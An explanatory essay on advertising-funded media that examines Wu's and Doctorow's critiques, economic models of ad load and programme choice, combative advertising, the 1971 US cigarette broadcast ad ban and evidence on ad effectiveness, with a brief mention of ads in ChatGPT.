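# Advertising, competition for attention and the quality of media, from the telephone to AI products

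## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Advertising pays for much of what people read, watch and search. A company offers something people want, free or below cost, and sells advertisers the chance to get their attention while they use it. Economists call this a two-sided market, because the business serves both an audience and the advertisers who want to reach it. Newspapers have worked this way since the 1830s, and broadcasters, search engines and social networks later adopted the model. Meta and X get about 90% of their revenue from advertisers and Google about 75%, according to the legal scholar John Newman's *Attention Capitalism* (2026). Newman also cites an estimate that American adults spent well over 700 billion hours on such products in 2016.

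Many critics hold that advertising money spoils whatever it pays for. They argue that companies that sell attention compete to take more of it until the audience, and sometimes the advertisers, are worse off. Some critics now apply this argument to AI. The researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over ads in ChatGPT, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She does not think ads are bad in themselves, but she accused the company of repeating Facebook's mistakes.

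*Ad load* is the amount of advertising a user meets per unit of use, such as minutes of commercials per hour or ads per hundred posts. *Nuisance cost* is the money value of the time, irritation or distraction an ad causes the person who sees it. If you would pay up to two cents to skip an ad, its nuisance cost to you is two cents. *Engagement* is measured use, such as time spent, clicks, replies and return visits. Companies try to increase it because a platform's value typically depends on how long people stay and how deeply they interact, as *Antitrust, Attention, and Mental Health* (2022) explains, and because each click yields data for targeting ads. None of these terms measures quality, since people sit through a heavy ad load for a superb programme and also spend hours on sites they wish they had closed.

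Advertisers reached the main American media at roughly these dates:

- 1833, mass newspapers: the *New York Sun* sells for a penny and relies on advertisers (older papers had carried notices).
- 1922, radio: the New York station WEAF sells airtime to a property company.
- 1941, television: a New York station broadcasts a commercial for Bulova watches.
- 1970s, telephone: selling by phone grows into an industry.
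- 1978, email: a computer salesman sends a pitch to several hundred users of ARPANET, the internet's forerunner.
- Late 1970s, cable: new cable-only channels such as ESPN carry commercials.
- 1994, the web: the online magazine HotWired sells banner ads.
- 1998, search: GoTo.com sells places in its results; Google starts AdWords in 2000.
- 2007, social media: Facebook opens its Facebook Ads system, after smaller experiments.
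- 2022, subscription streaming: Netflix adds a cheaper plan with commercials.
- 2026, ChatGPT: OpenAI begins testing ads on 9 February, by the account of CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic.

### Wu's history of the attention merchants

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, wrote the best-known history of the business, *The Attention Merchants* (2016). In *Paying (for) Attention*, he told Columbia Law School that an attention merchant is anyone who attracts attention to resell it. Wu considers Benjamin Day, founder of the *Sun*, the first. In a Shorenstein Center talk, *The Battle for Our Attention* (2016), he explained that Day cut the price of a paper to a penny, printed human-interest stories for a mass readership and treated the readers as his product. In each later medium, someone has gathered an audience and sold it in the same way.

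Wu has two reasons to expect quality to suffer. Attention merchants compete for the same hours, and in the short run lurid material tends to win. Advertisers also want large audiences, so a programme that a few people would love does not get made, while a subscription service can survive with a small, devoted audience. Wu's example is American television in the late 1950s, when networks lost money on whatever they ran against *I Love Lucy* and Edward R. Murrow's *See It Now* ended because its ratings were too low. The two reasons are somewhat different, since competition for attention would lead to outrage and the need for large audiences would lead to blandness.

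The claim also describes a gradual decline. Wu thinks Google's early search ads made the product better. Then, as the demands of the advertising model grew, Google blurred the line between ads and ordinary results.

Eventually people revolt. Paris restricted posters around the turn of the twentieth century, Zenith sold a gun-shaped remote control for silencing commercials, and web users installed ad blockers. These revolts tend to be partial. For example, The Baffler's *The Attention Deficit*, an essay on the book, notes that one ad blocker let supposedly non-invasive ads through by default.

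In Wu's view, the bargain is at least somewhat consensual, and "sometimes it's even a good deal". Wu does not call advertisers evil. The strongest version of the thesis is therefore that the terms get worse over time unless the audience polices them.

### Doctorow's account of platform decay

Unlike Wu, who describes a medium, the writer and activist Cory Doctorow describes the life of a single company. In *Tiktok's enshittification*, a January 2023 post on the blog Pluralistic, he argued that platforms are good to their users at first, then abuse them to please business customers, then abuse the business customers and keep the value for themselves. He calls this process "enshittification."

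Facebook is the main example. It began by showing people what their friends posted. Once everyone's friends were there, anyone who wanted to leave had to persuade them all to leave too, so Facebook could fill the feed with publishers' articles and then with cheap, finely targeted ads. After publishers and advertisers had also come to depend on it, Facebook cut the publishers' traffic and raised ad prices. Doctorow tells a similar story about Amazon, where sellers were by then paying more than 45% of the sale price in fees and ads filled half of the first five screens of results for "cat beds".

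The last stage matters because advertisers become victims too. Interviewed for Contagious' *Their imperative is to yank the enshittification lever every day*, Doctorow said that middlemen used to take 15% of the money in the ad market and that Google and Meta now take 51%. He also cites Procter & Gamble, which cut $100 million of targeted advertising in 2017 and saw no fall in sales. He attributes this to fraud, which may be right, but sales would also have held steady if the ads had been reaching real people who were going to buy the detergent anyway.

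### Too much competition or too little

Wu and Doctorow, who are often treated as making the same argument, nearly contradict each other about the cause of the harm. Wu blames competition, because more and more companies compete for the same attention, usually by lowering their standards. Wu's advice in 2016 was to "suck it up and pay for more stuff." Doctorow blames a lack of competition and thinks it is foolish to expect payment to buy a company's loyalty. *Paying for it doesn't make it a market*, a Pluralistic post of April 2024, rejects the slogan that if you are not paying for the product, you are the product. Doctorow says that Apple and Microsoft spy on their customers even though they charge them, and argues that how well a company treats people depends on whether they can leave.

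The gap has narrowed a little. According to Dohee Kim's review (2026), Wu's later book, *The Age of Extraction* (2025), is about how platforms dominate markets and extract value.

"Competition for attention" is ambiguous. Companies can compete by asking less of the audience, with fewer ads per hour, or by offering more gripping content. Newman reports some evidence that competition reduced the attention listeners had to give to ads on broadcast radio, where stations are much alike and listeners easily notice them. Newman expects competition to have less of this effect where products differ more, and attributes the present shape of these markets largely to American law, which let the big platforms buy rivals and enforce one-sided terms of service. If that is right, the decline is not inevitable.

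### Three assertions

People who say that advertising ruins media are claiming that the medium got worse, that advertising made it worse, and that the losses outweigh the gains. A critic can be right that the medium got worse but wrong about the cause, or right about both but wrong that the losses outweigh the gains.

To show a decline, a critic has to name what got worse and compare it at two dates, such as the share of a results page that is paid or how often a search turns up what the user wanted. More advertising is weak evidence on its own, because the extra money may have paid for better programmes. Rising engagement doesn't show whether quality fell, since people use a service more when it improves and also when it becomes harder to stop using. Steady or improving quality while ad revenue grew would count against the claim. Wu's 2016 remark that the major web platforms had improved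 for advertisers but not much for consumers is plausible but based on impression.

The best evidence on whether advertising lowers quality comes from changing the advertising and keeping everything else the same. A company might show fewer ads to a random group of users, or a law might shift advertising income in some towns but not others. Decay in services that charge money, which Doctorow alleges at Apple and Microsoft, counts against blaming advertising. So does any ad-funded medium that stayed good because its users could leave. Wu's best example in support of the claim is television, which he thinks improved as income from other sources reached half its revenue. But the number of channels multiplied over the same period, which could have improved programmes however they were funded.

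The last assertion, that losses exceed gains, needs some bookkeeping. What an advertiser pays a platform is not a loss to the two of them together; the money changes hands and cancels out of the sum. The total for everybody is

V − N + A − C + E

where V is the value users get from the service, N the nuisance cost of the ads, A the extra profit the ads bring advertisers before they pay for them, C the cost of running the service, and E the effect on everyone else. An arrangement is *negative-sum* when this total is lower than it would be under a stated alternative.

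### Worse than what?

The two natural alternatives to an ad-funded service are the same service funded another way, such as by subscriptions or taxes, and no service at all. The ad-funded service can easily be worse than one and better than the other.

An invented service has two possible users. A heavy user values it at $10 a month and bears a nuisance cost of $6 from ads. A casual user values it at $3 and bears a nuisance cost of $1. Serving each user costs $1, and showing ads to each brings advertisers $2 in extra profit. The company could instead charge $4 and show no ads, but the casual user would then stay away.

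| | Heavy user | Casual user | Company and advertisers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free with ads | $4 | $2 | $2 | $8 |
| Subscription at $4 | $6 | $0 | $3 | $9 |
| No service | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The ad-funded version is negative-sum compared with the subscription, because its total is a dollar lower, but it is far better than no product at all. The casual user would still prefer it. The result is sensitive to small changes. If the heavy user's nuisance cost were $4, the ad-funded total would be $10, more than the subscription's. If the ads only moved customers from one advertiser to another, the advertisers' joint gain would vanish and the total would drop to $4. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI platforms, similarly compares subscriptions with and without ads, and separates the gains to individual users, to consumers as a group and to society.

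Some advertising, such as spam and telemarketing calls, comes with no service attached. Newman calls this "pure attention exploitation", because the target never agreed to a trade and nobody can presume that both sides gain. The only alternative to a telemarketing call is no call, so the calls do more good than harm only if the caller's profit exceeds the irritation of everyone who picked up.

Nuisance cost is hard to measure. Doctorow notes that more than half of web users have installed an ad blocker, but because blockers are free, this tells us only that these users would rather not see ads, and little about what they would pay to avoid them. The effect on everyone else, E, is even harder to measure. Newman argues that heavy demands on attention leave people with less self-control and worse judgment afterwards, and cites a field study in which car buyers worn down by a vast number of options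 spent over a thousand dollars more than others. But that study was about choosing options for a car, and the theory of depleted willpower behind the argument has done badly in large replications, which Newman plays down.

### The case for advertising, and the newspapers

Defenders of advertising argue first that free products reach people who could not or would not pay, like the casual user above. They add that ads tell buyers what is for sale and help new firms challenge old ones, and that a company that spends heavily on promoting a product signals that it expects customers to come back. The economist Ciaran Driver lists several such arguments in a 2018 review of *The Attention Merchants* and finds most of them refutable. Defenders also make a historical argument, which has better evidence than most claims on either side.

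Most American newspapers in the later nineteenth century effectively belonged to a political party. The party's officials gave them public money, chiefly by paying them to print new laws. Brooklyn capped the sum at $100,000 for four official papers, about $1.5 million in 2000 dollars. In return, the party restricted what they printed. Maria Petrova's *Newspapers and Parties* (2011) tested whether advertising made papers more independent. An editor who slants the news loses readers, and each lost reader costs the paper more where advertising rates are higher, so papers in those places should have become independent first.

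Petrova's 2009 working paper used an advertising agency's directory covering 7,319 newspapers between 1880 and 1885. Where local advertising was more profitable by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between places), a newspaper was 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to be independent, depending on the method. New newspapers followed the same pattern.

Towns that were growing richer may have wanted both more advertising and less partisan news. To rule this out, Petrova used local rules against outdoor advertising, which spread after a scandal over a patent-medicine ad painted on a rock near Niagara Falls. In Massachusetts cities that adopted the rules, advertisers had more reason to buy newspaper space, whatever the readers' politics. The effect remained but became very large, at 44 to 73 percentage points, which Petrova attributes to measurement error in the simpler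 estimates. Estimates this large are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

This is good evidence on cause, and it goes against the critics when the alternative to advertising is party patronage. It covers only one kind of quality, independence from parties, and Petrova notes that independent papers differed from partisan ones more in who controlled them than in how biased they were. Politics also mattered, since county seats, where parties had more printing contracts to hand out, had fewer independent papers despite higher advertising rates. The directory recorded each paper's party but not how it treated its advertisers, so the study cannot show whether editors who stopped depending on parties began to defer to advertisers.

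## How advertising revenue decides the number of ads

The amount of advertising time a commercial station sells depends on what advertisers will pay and how many viewers the ads drive off. In *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (2005), the economists Anderson and Coate found that a free market can carry too many ads or too few. Many later models of ad-funded media start from theirs.

### A price paid in attention

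The model has viewers, advertisers and a station that earns all its income from advertisers. Viewers enjoy the programme, but each minute of ads reduces its value to them by a fixed amount. Some advertisers gain more than others from reaching a viewer, so the station has to lower its price to sell more minutes.

Viewers hand over no money, but the ads work like a price. Anderson and Gabszewicz (2005), in *The media and advertising*, define the *full price* of a channel as

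s + γa

where s is the subscription, a the number of ad minutes and γ the nuisance cost of each minute. On a free station s is zero, and the station raises its price to viewers by adding minutes. More minutes also mean a lower price per viewer for advertisers. Anderson, Foros and Kind (2023), in *Ad-platform Competition with Endogenous Bilateral Multi-homing*, call this a see-saw.

Anderson and Coate take a generous view of advertising. They assume that each ad tells viewers about a new product they would not otherwise hear of, and that the seller charges buyers everything the product is worth to them. The most an advertiser would pay for a minute of advertising therefore equals what the ad adds to everyone's combined benefit.

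### Too few ads or too many

Suppose the a-th minute of ads in a programme is worth 20 − a cents per viewer to its buyer, and viewers stay whatever the station does. To sell a minutes, the station must charge every buyer a price that the last one will accept, so it earns a(20 − a) cents per viewer. Revenue is highest at 10 minutes, when the station earns 100 cents per viewer. Selling an eleventh minute would lower the price of each minute from 10 cents to 9 and reduce revenue to 99 cents.

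Counting everyone's gains and losses, another minute of ads is worth running as long as 20 − a is more than the nuisance to viewers. The station runs 10 minutes whatever the nuisance, because annoying viewers doesn't reduce its revenue as long as they stay. If the nuisance is 5 cents a minute, the best number is 15, and the station runs too few because it holds minutes back to keep the price up. If the nuisance is 15 cents, the best number is 5, and the station runs twice as many.

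The textbook remedy is a tax that makes each advertiser pay for the annoyance it causes, so that only ads worth more than the annoyance run. Anderson and Coate point out that the station's price already works like such a tax. In this example the price is 10 cents a minute, which is right if the annoyance is 10 cents, too high if it is 5 and too low if it is 15. The station sets the price to maximise its revenue, so it would equal the annoyance only by chance.

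If each minute of ads is an 18-cent nuisance to a viewer, the ads do more harm than good. Ten minutes are worth 150 cents per viewer to advertisers, but the nuisance is 180 cents, a net loss of 30. People will still watch a programme worth 200 cents to them, because they come out 20 cents ahead. Leaving aside the cost of making the programme, the combined benefit to the viewer and advertisers is 170 cents. It would be zero without the programme, but 200 if someone funded the programme another way, so the ads are negative-sum compared with other funding.

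A legal cap on ad minutes can reduce the number of ads, and the European Union had one at the time, at an average of nine minutes an hour. In the 15-cent case, a cap of five minutes gives the best ad load. But it also cuts the station's income from 100 cents per viewer to 75, so the station would drop a programme that costs 80 cents per viewer to make. Anderson (2005), in *Regulation of television advertising*, warns that caps can reduce the quality and variety of programmes for this reason, even where there are too many ads.

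Whether there are too many ads depends on what they are worth to society as well as on how annoying they are. An ad is worth more than the advertiser pays for it if buyers keep some of the benefit of the products they discover, and less if it mainly takes customers from a rival. If ads make people crave things they do not really want, the best number of ads is zero and, as Anderson and Coate acknowledge, tax-funded broadcasting is better than commercial broadcasting.

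### Rival stations and single owners

Now suppose viewers can leave. Two stations show different kinds of programme, and viewers' tastes are spread evenly between them. Each programme is worth 200 cents to the people who like it most and 120 to the people who like it least. The nuisance cost is 15 cents a minute.

If both stations run 10 minutes, either can cut one minute and earn 99 cents per viewer instead of 100, while its audience grows by about 19%. The other station then has to cut too. In Anderson and Coate's model, the rivals stop at the number of minutes where

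R′(a) / R(a) = γ / τ

R(a) is income per viewer, R′(a) is what one more minute of ads adds to it, and τ is the gap between the keenest and least keen viewers, here 80 cents. The two sides are equal at 4 minutes, where they are 12/64 and 15/80. Cutting ads below 4 minutes would lose more in ad sales than the larger audience would bring in.

The table compares these rivals with a single owner who runs both stations. The net gain is the ads' value to advertisers minus their harm to viewers, in cents per viewer.

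| | Minutes, nuisance 5 cents | Net gain | Minutes, nuisance 15 cents | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 15 | 112.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Two rivals | 7.1 | 82 | 4 | 12 |
| Single owner | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

When ads are very annoying, competition brings the ad load close to the best level. When they are only mildly annoying, a single owner already runs too few ads and competition cuts the number further, so total welfare is 18 cents higher with the single owner. Anderson and Coate conclude that we shouldn't presume a media monopoly lowers total welfare. There are too many ads once the nuisance exceeds 10 cents a minute under a single owner, or about 16 cents with these two rivals.

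Viewers are better off with competition in both cases. At the higher nuisance cost, they put up with 60 cents' worth of ads instead of 150. The monopoly has the higher total at the lower nuisance cost only because a cent of advertisers' profit counts the same as a cent of viewers' irritation.

The single owner may also close a channel. In the 5-cent case, everyone would sit through 10 minutes of ads on either channel, so the second channel brings in no extra revenue. Closing it would save the owner the cost of running it, but would leave the average viewer with a programme worth 20 cents less to them, which more than cancels the 18-cent advantage.

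Competition does not always reduce the number of ads. A single station may run fewer ads than two rivals would if its ads make people switch off the set. For competition to reduce ads, viewers also need to know how many a channel carries before they choose it. Anderson, Foros and Kind consider people who learn this only after they have joined a site or finished a film. If these people each use just one outlet, a company gains no audience by cutting ads, so it runs as many as a monopolist would. This fits Newman's evidence from radio, where listeners easily notice the ads.

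### Charging viewers as well

Wu's advice was to pay for more of our media. In this model, paying removes most of the ads but can still leave viewers worse off. Suppose the single station, with a nuisance of 18 cents and a programme worth 200, can charge a subscription. Each cent of annoyance now reduces what it can charge by a cent, so it cuts the ads to one minute and charges 182 cents.

| Cents per viewer | Free, 10 minutes of ads | Subscription of 182, 1 minute of ads |
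|---|---|---|
| Viewers keep | 20 | 0 |
| Advertisers keep | 50 | 0.5 |
| Station earns | 100 | 201 |
| Total | 170 | 201.5 |

The total rises by 31.5 cents, and the station gains more than that. Competition reduces this effect but doesn't reverse it. With the two rivals and a nuisance of 15 cents, ads fall from 4 minutes to 2.5, but each station adds a subscription of about 36 cents, so the full price rises from 60 cents to about 74. Anderson and Coate prove that whenever stations choose to charge and the number of programmes stays the same, both viewers and advertisers lose.

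But the number of programmes may change. Subscriptions can pay for programmes that advertising alone would not cover, and viewers may gain more from these than they lose through the higher price. Subscriptions also shut out people who would have watched for free, even though letting them watch would cost nothing extra.

### When people use several outlets

In Anderson and Coate's basic model, each viewer watches one channel, so advertisers can reach that viewer only there. But someone who reads three news sites can see the same ad on any of them. In *Either or Both Competition* (Ambrus, Calvano and Reisinger, 2015), people join every outlet whose content they value more than they dislike its ads, regardless of which other outlets they use.

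Suppose informing someone about a product is worth 10 cents to an advertiser, and its ads on any one outlet have a 50% chance of informing them. A person who uses only one outlet is worth 5 cents to that outlet. A person who uses two is worth only 2.5 cents to each, because half the time the other outlet's ads have already informed them.

When a rival arrives and shares some of an outlet's audience, the outlet has a reason to run fewer ads, because more of them are wasted on people who have already got the message. But driving away a shared user also costs it half as much as before, which encourages it to run more.

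Ambrus and colleagues show that the result depends on people's tastes. People who like one sports channel usually like another, so most of a sports channel's audience is already shared. If the channel cut ads, many of the viewers it gained would watch only that channel. These viewers are the valuable ones, so ad load falls. When people who like one outlet tend to dislike the other, as with Fox News and MSNBC, the viewers an outlet would lose by showing more ads are mostly shared, so ad load rises.

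They tested this on 68 American cable channels between 1989 and 2002. For most channels, each new competitor of the same broad type was associated with about 0.7% more ad slots per hour. The number of slots hardly changed for sports channels or for film and series channels, where they expected viewers to have similar tastes. They predicted the direction of this difference, but they call the evidence only suggestive. They had no direct measure of viewers' tastes. Companies also choose when to launch channels, and may do so when demand for advertising is growing, which would raise the number of ads anyway.

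Having too few ads is also less likely when outlets share audiences. Anderson and Coate found that when viewers can switch channels, a station that holds back ad minutes to keep its price up loses advertisers who can reach the same viewers elsewhere. If ads on an outlet reach shared and exclusive users equally well, the model by Ambrus and colleagues always has too many ads, and a merger does not change the number. But they note that this result depends on all advertisers being alike. If some value an ad more than others, outlets again have a reason to hold ad minutes back.

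### Which programmes get made

The way a station earns its money also affects what it shows. Advertisers pay for each viewer they reach, so someone who would pay $20 for a programme brings in no more revenue than someone who leaves it on while cooking.

Peter Steiner's 1952 model is the classic account of why competing channels show the same type of programme. In Anderson and Gabszewicz's example of the model, 67% of people will watch only game shows and the rest only sports. Two competing channels will both show game shows, because half of 67% is slightly more than 33%, and the sports fans get nothing. One company that owned both channels would show one of each, since a second game show would only take viewers from its first.

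This conclusion holds only under narrow assumptions. A third competing channel would show sports, because a third game show would get only 22% of the audience. In 1977 Jack Beebe dropped the assumption that people refuse to watch anything but their favourite. If everyone will watch a game show when nothing else is on, a single owner has no reason to make anything else, while competitors will try other programmes to win viewers from each other. Anderson and Coate add that two channels with identical programmes would keep cutting their ads to attract each other's viewers until neither made any money, so they have a reason to show different programmes. Steiner missed this because he assumed the number of ads was fixed.

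The objection that ad funding ignores how much people care has held up better. In *Television Programming, Monopolistic Competition, and Welfare*, Spence and Owen (1977) studied which programmes the market selects when some viewers would pay much more than others. Wildman and Owen later summarised the findings in *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry*, writing that advertising is biased against programmes that have small audiences, that people value intensely or that cost a lot to make.

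For example, a million people might each value a quiz at 10 cents, and a hundred thousand might each value an opera at $3, making the opera worth three times as much in total. But if advertisers pay 10 cents a viewer, the quiz earns $100,000 and the opera $10,000. If each costs $50,000 to make, only the quiz gets made. Adding channels does not help, because the opera would lose money on any channel funded by ads, though subscriptions could pay for it. This supports Wu's argument about advertisers' need for large audiences.

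Wildman and Owen also describe how a move to paid programmes might hurt some viewers. When the opera fans leave, the free programme they used to watch loses viewers and money. It may get worse or go off the air, and the people who liked it best may lose more than the opera fans gain. Ad funding also favours some viewers over others, because advertisers pay more to reach people who are likely to buy. Anderson and Gabszewicz expect programmes to lean towards those people's tastes.

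Advertising can also pay for too many channels. In the two-station example with a nuisance of 5 cents, the second channel gives viewers programmes that better suit their tastes, which is worth 20 cents to the average viewer. But it would earn about 46 cents for every viewer in the market, all at the first station's expense, so someone would open it even if it cost 40 cents per viewer to run.

### When ads drive away contributors

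On a social network the users make the content, so ads can lower its quality by changing who stays. Zhang (2025), in *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content*, models two such platforms. Users care about the average quality of posts and about how many other people are there, and Zhang assumes that those who care most about quality also write the best posts. A user's benefit from a platform is

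Q + βn − a

where Q is the average quality of posts, n the platform's share of all users, a its ad load (in the same units as quality) and β how much this user cares about size compared with quality.

When the larger platform adds ads, the users who care least about size leave first, and they are the best contributors. Suppose the posts of the most quality-minded users are better by 0.1 than those of the least quality-minded, and the smaller platform has no ads. If the larger platform raises its ad load from 0.03 to 0.07, the smaller platform's share of users doubles from 10% to 20%, and the average post on the larger one gets only slightly worse. If the ad load goes above 0.075, the larger platform loses all its users. With a quality gap of 0.2, that limit would be 0.025. So the more a platform depends on its best contributors, the fewer ads it can show without losing everyone.

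Zhang also concludes that one platform will take the whole market, but the paper's formulas do not support this. If the dominant platform's ad load is 0.075, a rival with a load of 0.05 would keep about 9% of users and make a profit. Zhang assumes that the most demanding users are also the best contributors. This is plausible for hobby forums, but Zhang does not test it. The paper's main illustration is an economics jobs forum, with toxic posts standing in for ads.

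### What a decline would take

These models show what ad load a company will choose in given conditions. They don't imply that ad-funded media must get worse over time, since a medium in these models declines only if the conditions change.

The two rival stations show how this could happen. When the nuisance is 15 cents per minute of ads, each station runs 4 minutes. If one buys the other, or if viewers can no longer switch, the ad load rises to 10 minutes, the cost to viewers rises from 60 cents to 150, and the net gain from the ads falls from 12 cents to nothing. This is roughly the decline Doctorow describes, and a new competitor could reverse it. An existing ad load would also be more likely to be too high if ads became more intrusive or benefited society less.

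Wu's explanation that more competition makes media worse holds for the number of ads, but under narrower conditions. In the model of Ambrus and colleagues, new competitors increase the number of ads when outlets share an audience but appeal to opposite tastes, or when people who use several outlets are harder to reach with an ad. Wu and Doctorow could therefore both be right about different media.

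## When rival advertisers' spending cancels out

Anderson and Coate assumed that every ad introduces viewers to a product they would otherwise have missed. But many ads are for colas and detergents that everybody knows, and some of the sales they win come from rivals. In the example of a single owner who runs 10 minutes of ads, each minute bothers a viewer by 15 cents, so viewers lose 150 cents each and advertisers gain the same amount. If a third of that gain came out of rivals' profits, the ads would be worth only 100 cents per viewer to advertisers as a group and would do 50 cents more harm than good.

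### Constructive and combative advertising

Alfred Marshall drew this distinction about a century ago. According to *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003), he called advertising constructive when it tells people what products exist, where to find them and what they do, and combative when it repeats a message to take buyers from a rival. He thought combative advertising could be wasteful.

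Later economists disagreed about why people respond to ads. On the persuasive view, which dominated the first half of the twentieth century, ads change people's tastes and make them loyal to brands that hardly differ, so firms can charge more and newcomers struggle. On the informative view, which Chicago School economists championed from the 1960s, ads reduce the effort of finding out about products, which helps new firms and forces old ones to compete. On the complementary view, ads add something that buyers enjoy along with the product, such as prestige. Bagwell concludes that none of these views holds in every market.

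### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two firms earn 10 each. An advertising campaign costs 3 and takes 5 from the rival.

| | Firm B does not advertise | Firm B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A does not advertise | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 12 |
| Firm A advertises | A 12, B 5 | A 7, B 7 |

A firm earns 2 more by advertising, whatever its rival does. Both therefore advertise, and each earns 7 instead of the 10 it would have earned if neither had advertised. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

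The 6 that the firms spend between them is income to the media. Together with the firms' 14, it makes up the original 20. Society loses only through the nuisance of the ads, through content distorted to suit advertisers, and through the resources used up, such as the labour of the people who write and film the commercials. Against these losses, the money may pay for programmes, such as a good drama, that people value at more than they cost to make.

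The result depends on where the 5 comes from. If a campaign attracts new customers and takes none from the rival, both firms advertise, each earns 12 and there is no dilemma. Some ads help the rival, as when an ad for one brand of oat milk persuades people to try another. If a campaign costs 3 and brings 2 to each firm, a firm that advertises alone earns only 9. Neither firm then advertises, which is too little advertising, because each would earn 11 if both did.

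### The American ban on broadcast cigarette ads

Firms caught in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a law that stops them all from advertising, and American cigarette companies came close to asking for one. Six firms sold over 99% of the country's cigarettes, and taxes and tobacco costs left them little room to cut prices, as Doron explains in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*. They competed through ads instead. A Philip Morris executive said the main purpose of television advertising was to "switch people from one brand to another".

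In 1968 the brokerage Smith, Barney estimated that ending broadcast advertising would have raised that year's earnings per share by about 25% at the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at two smaller companies. The next year the tobacco industry's spokesman, Joseph Cullman, offered to withdraw all broadcast ads by September 1970 if Congress would waive the antitrust laws, since a joint withdrawal might have counted as collusion. Congress instead banned the ads starting 2 January 1971.

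But the companies also had a reason to leave the air that may have mattered more to them than escaping each other's commercials: they could escape anti-smoking messages. From 1967 the Federal Communications Commission required stations that ran cigarette commercials to carry these messages too, one for every three commercials according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. Doron puts the airtime at $50 million a year. Cigarette consumption per person fell by 2.6% a year while the messages ran. Once the ban took cigarette commercials off the air, stations no longer had to carry the messages, and total cigarette sales rose by an average of 2.5% a year for five years.

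The savings on advertising did not last either. The industry spent $80 million less in 1971 than in 1970. Doron says that spending stayed well below its earlier average for the next five years, but Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, found that it passed its pre-ban level within those five years. The companies still wanted each other's customers, so they moved into print. Their newspaper advertising alone grew from $14 million in 1970 to $104 million in 1975.

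Economists also disagree about whether the ban raised profits. Iwasaki and Tremblay (2009), in *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*, list two studies in which the industry gained from the ban and two studies of share prices in which it did not. Higher profits would not prove that rival advertising had been cancelling out, because they could come from weaker competition as well as from lower advertising bills. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, concluded that the ban reduced competition, while Bihari and Seldon (2006) found that it reduced the companies' market power.

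Iwasaki and Tremblay tried a different test, using annual data for 1963 to 2002 to estimate the cheapest mix of labour, materials, equipment and marketing that would have produced each year's sales. By this measure, the industry could have avoided about 20% of its costs before the ban and 10% between 1971 and 1986. They conclude that the industry as a whole would have done best with no broadcast advertising, which is what the dilemma predicts. I would not rely too heavily on this result, though.

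The avoidable share was back up to 23% between 1987 and 1998, when the companies were competing through discounts and promotions. If sales held up after 1971 because the warnings had gone, the method would wrongly count the commercials as wasted money.

The cigarette industry was probably in something like a prisoner's dilemma. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) reports that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban, as you would expect if advertising mainly moved smokers between brands. But the ban changed too many things at once to show how much money the companies had been wasting on advertising.

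### What advertisers get for their money

Advertising can also waste money when no rival's spending offsets it. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman measured the returns on television ads for 288 established American brands of packaged goods, using weekly sales from 12,671 stores between 2010 and 2014.

Companies advertise most where and when they expect to sell most, which makes it hard to tell how much the advertising itself adds to sales. Shapiro and colleagues therefore compared each store with itself over time, after removing seasonal patterns and national trends. Much of the remaining variation in advertising came from the way stations sell airtime. Advertisers buy as much as 80% of it well in advance, and what they can buy later depends on which slots are left in each city. As a check, the researchers looked only at counties along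 the borders between television markets, where neighbours see different amounts of advertising, and got nearly the same results.

For the median brand, 10% more advertising raised sales by about 0.14%. A simple comparison of advertising and sales would have made the effect look twice as large. Assuming manufacturers keep 30% of the retail price as margin, the median brand lost 88 cents of every dollar it spent on ads in a given week, and only 12% of brands profited from that spending. 34% of brands earned more than they would have by never advertising, but for most brands the estimates were too imprecise to tell a gain from a loss.

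Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers overrate advertising because they rely on those simple comparisons, or because they could lose their jobs if they admitted that a campaign failed. The results may not apply to new products, which the sample mostly left out.

Unlike the firms in the prisoner's dilemma, most of these brands seem to lose money because their ads barely work. In the dilemma, each firm gets back 5 for every 3 it spends as long as its rival's spending stays the same, a return of 67%. Shapiro and colleagues also held rivals' advertising constant, and most brands still lost money. Rivals' ads typically did little damage. Ads for the leading competitor significantly reduced a brand's sales in about 10% of cases and significantly increased them in another 10%.

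Search ads can also fail because they reach people who would have bought anyway. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) demonstrated this at eBay. When eBay stopped buying ads on searches that included its own name, over 99% of the lost clicks came back through the free results. The company then switched off its other Google search ads in randomly chosen regions. Sales there fell by less than 1%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change, and the estimated return on the ads was −63%. Most of the money had gone on regular customers who would have bought without the ads. The same may have been true of the ads that Procter & Gamble cut in 2017.

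eBay's ads brought in new and occasional customers. Almost everyone has heard of eBay, so its results are a poor guide to what a little-known shop would lose by not advertising.

### When advertising helps buyers and small firms

The best-known evidence for the informative view concerns eyeglasses. In the 1960s, some American states banned opticians from advertising. Lee Benham's *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses* (1972) used a 1963 survey to compare what people paid in different states. Glasses cost about $33 on average in states with complete bans and $26 in states with no restrictions. Opticians' ads cost money, but the competition they created lowered prices by more than the ads raised them. States with bans may have differed in other ways, such as how much power they gave the profession, so advertising may not explain the whole gap.

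Bans can also protect established brands. *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* studied Quebec's ban on advertising to children and found that older, better-known cereals gained market share from newer ones. After the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, smokers became more likely to stick with their usual brand, according to *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986).

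Even combative ads can inform people. John Calfee, a former economist at the Federal Trade Commission, argued in an essay on the Cato Institute's site that cigarette companies used to attack each other with blunt claims about the health effects of smoking. Smaller firms used such ads to win customers from larger ones, even though they sometimes hurt the industry as a whole. A truce would have benefited the companies but deprived smokers of a source of warnings.

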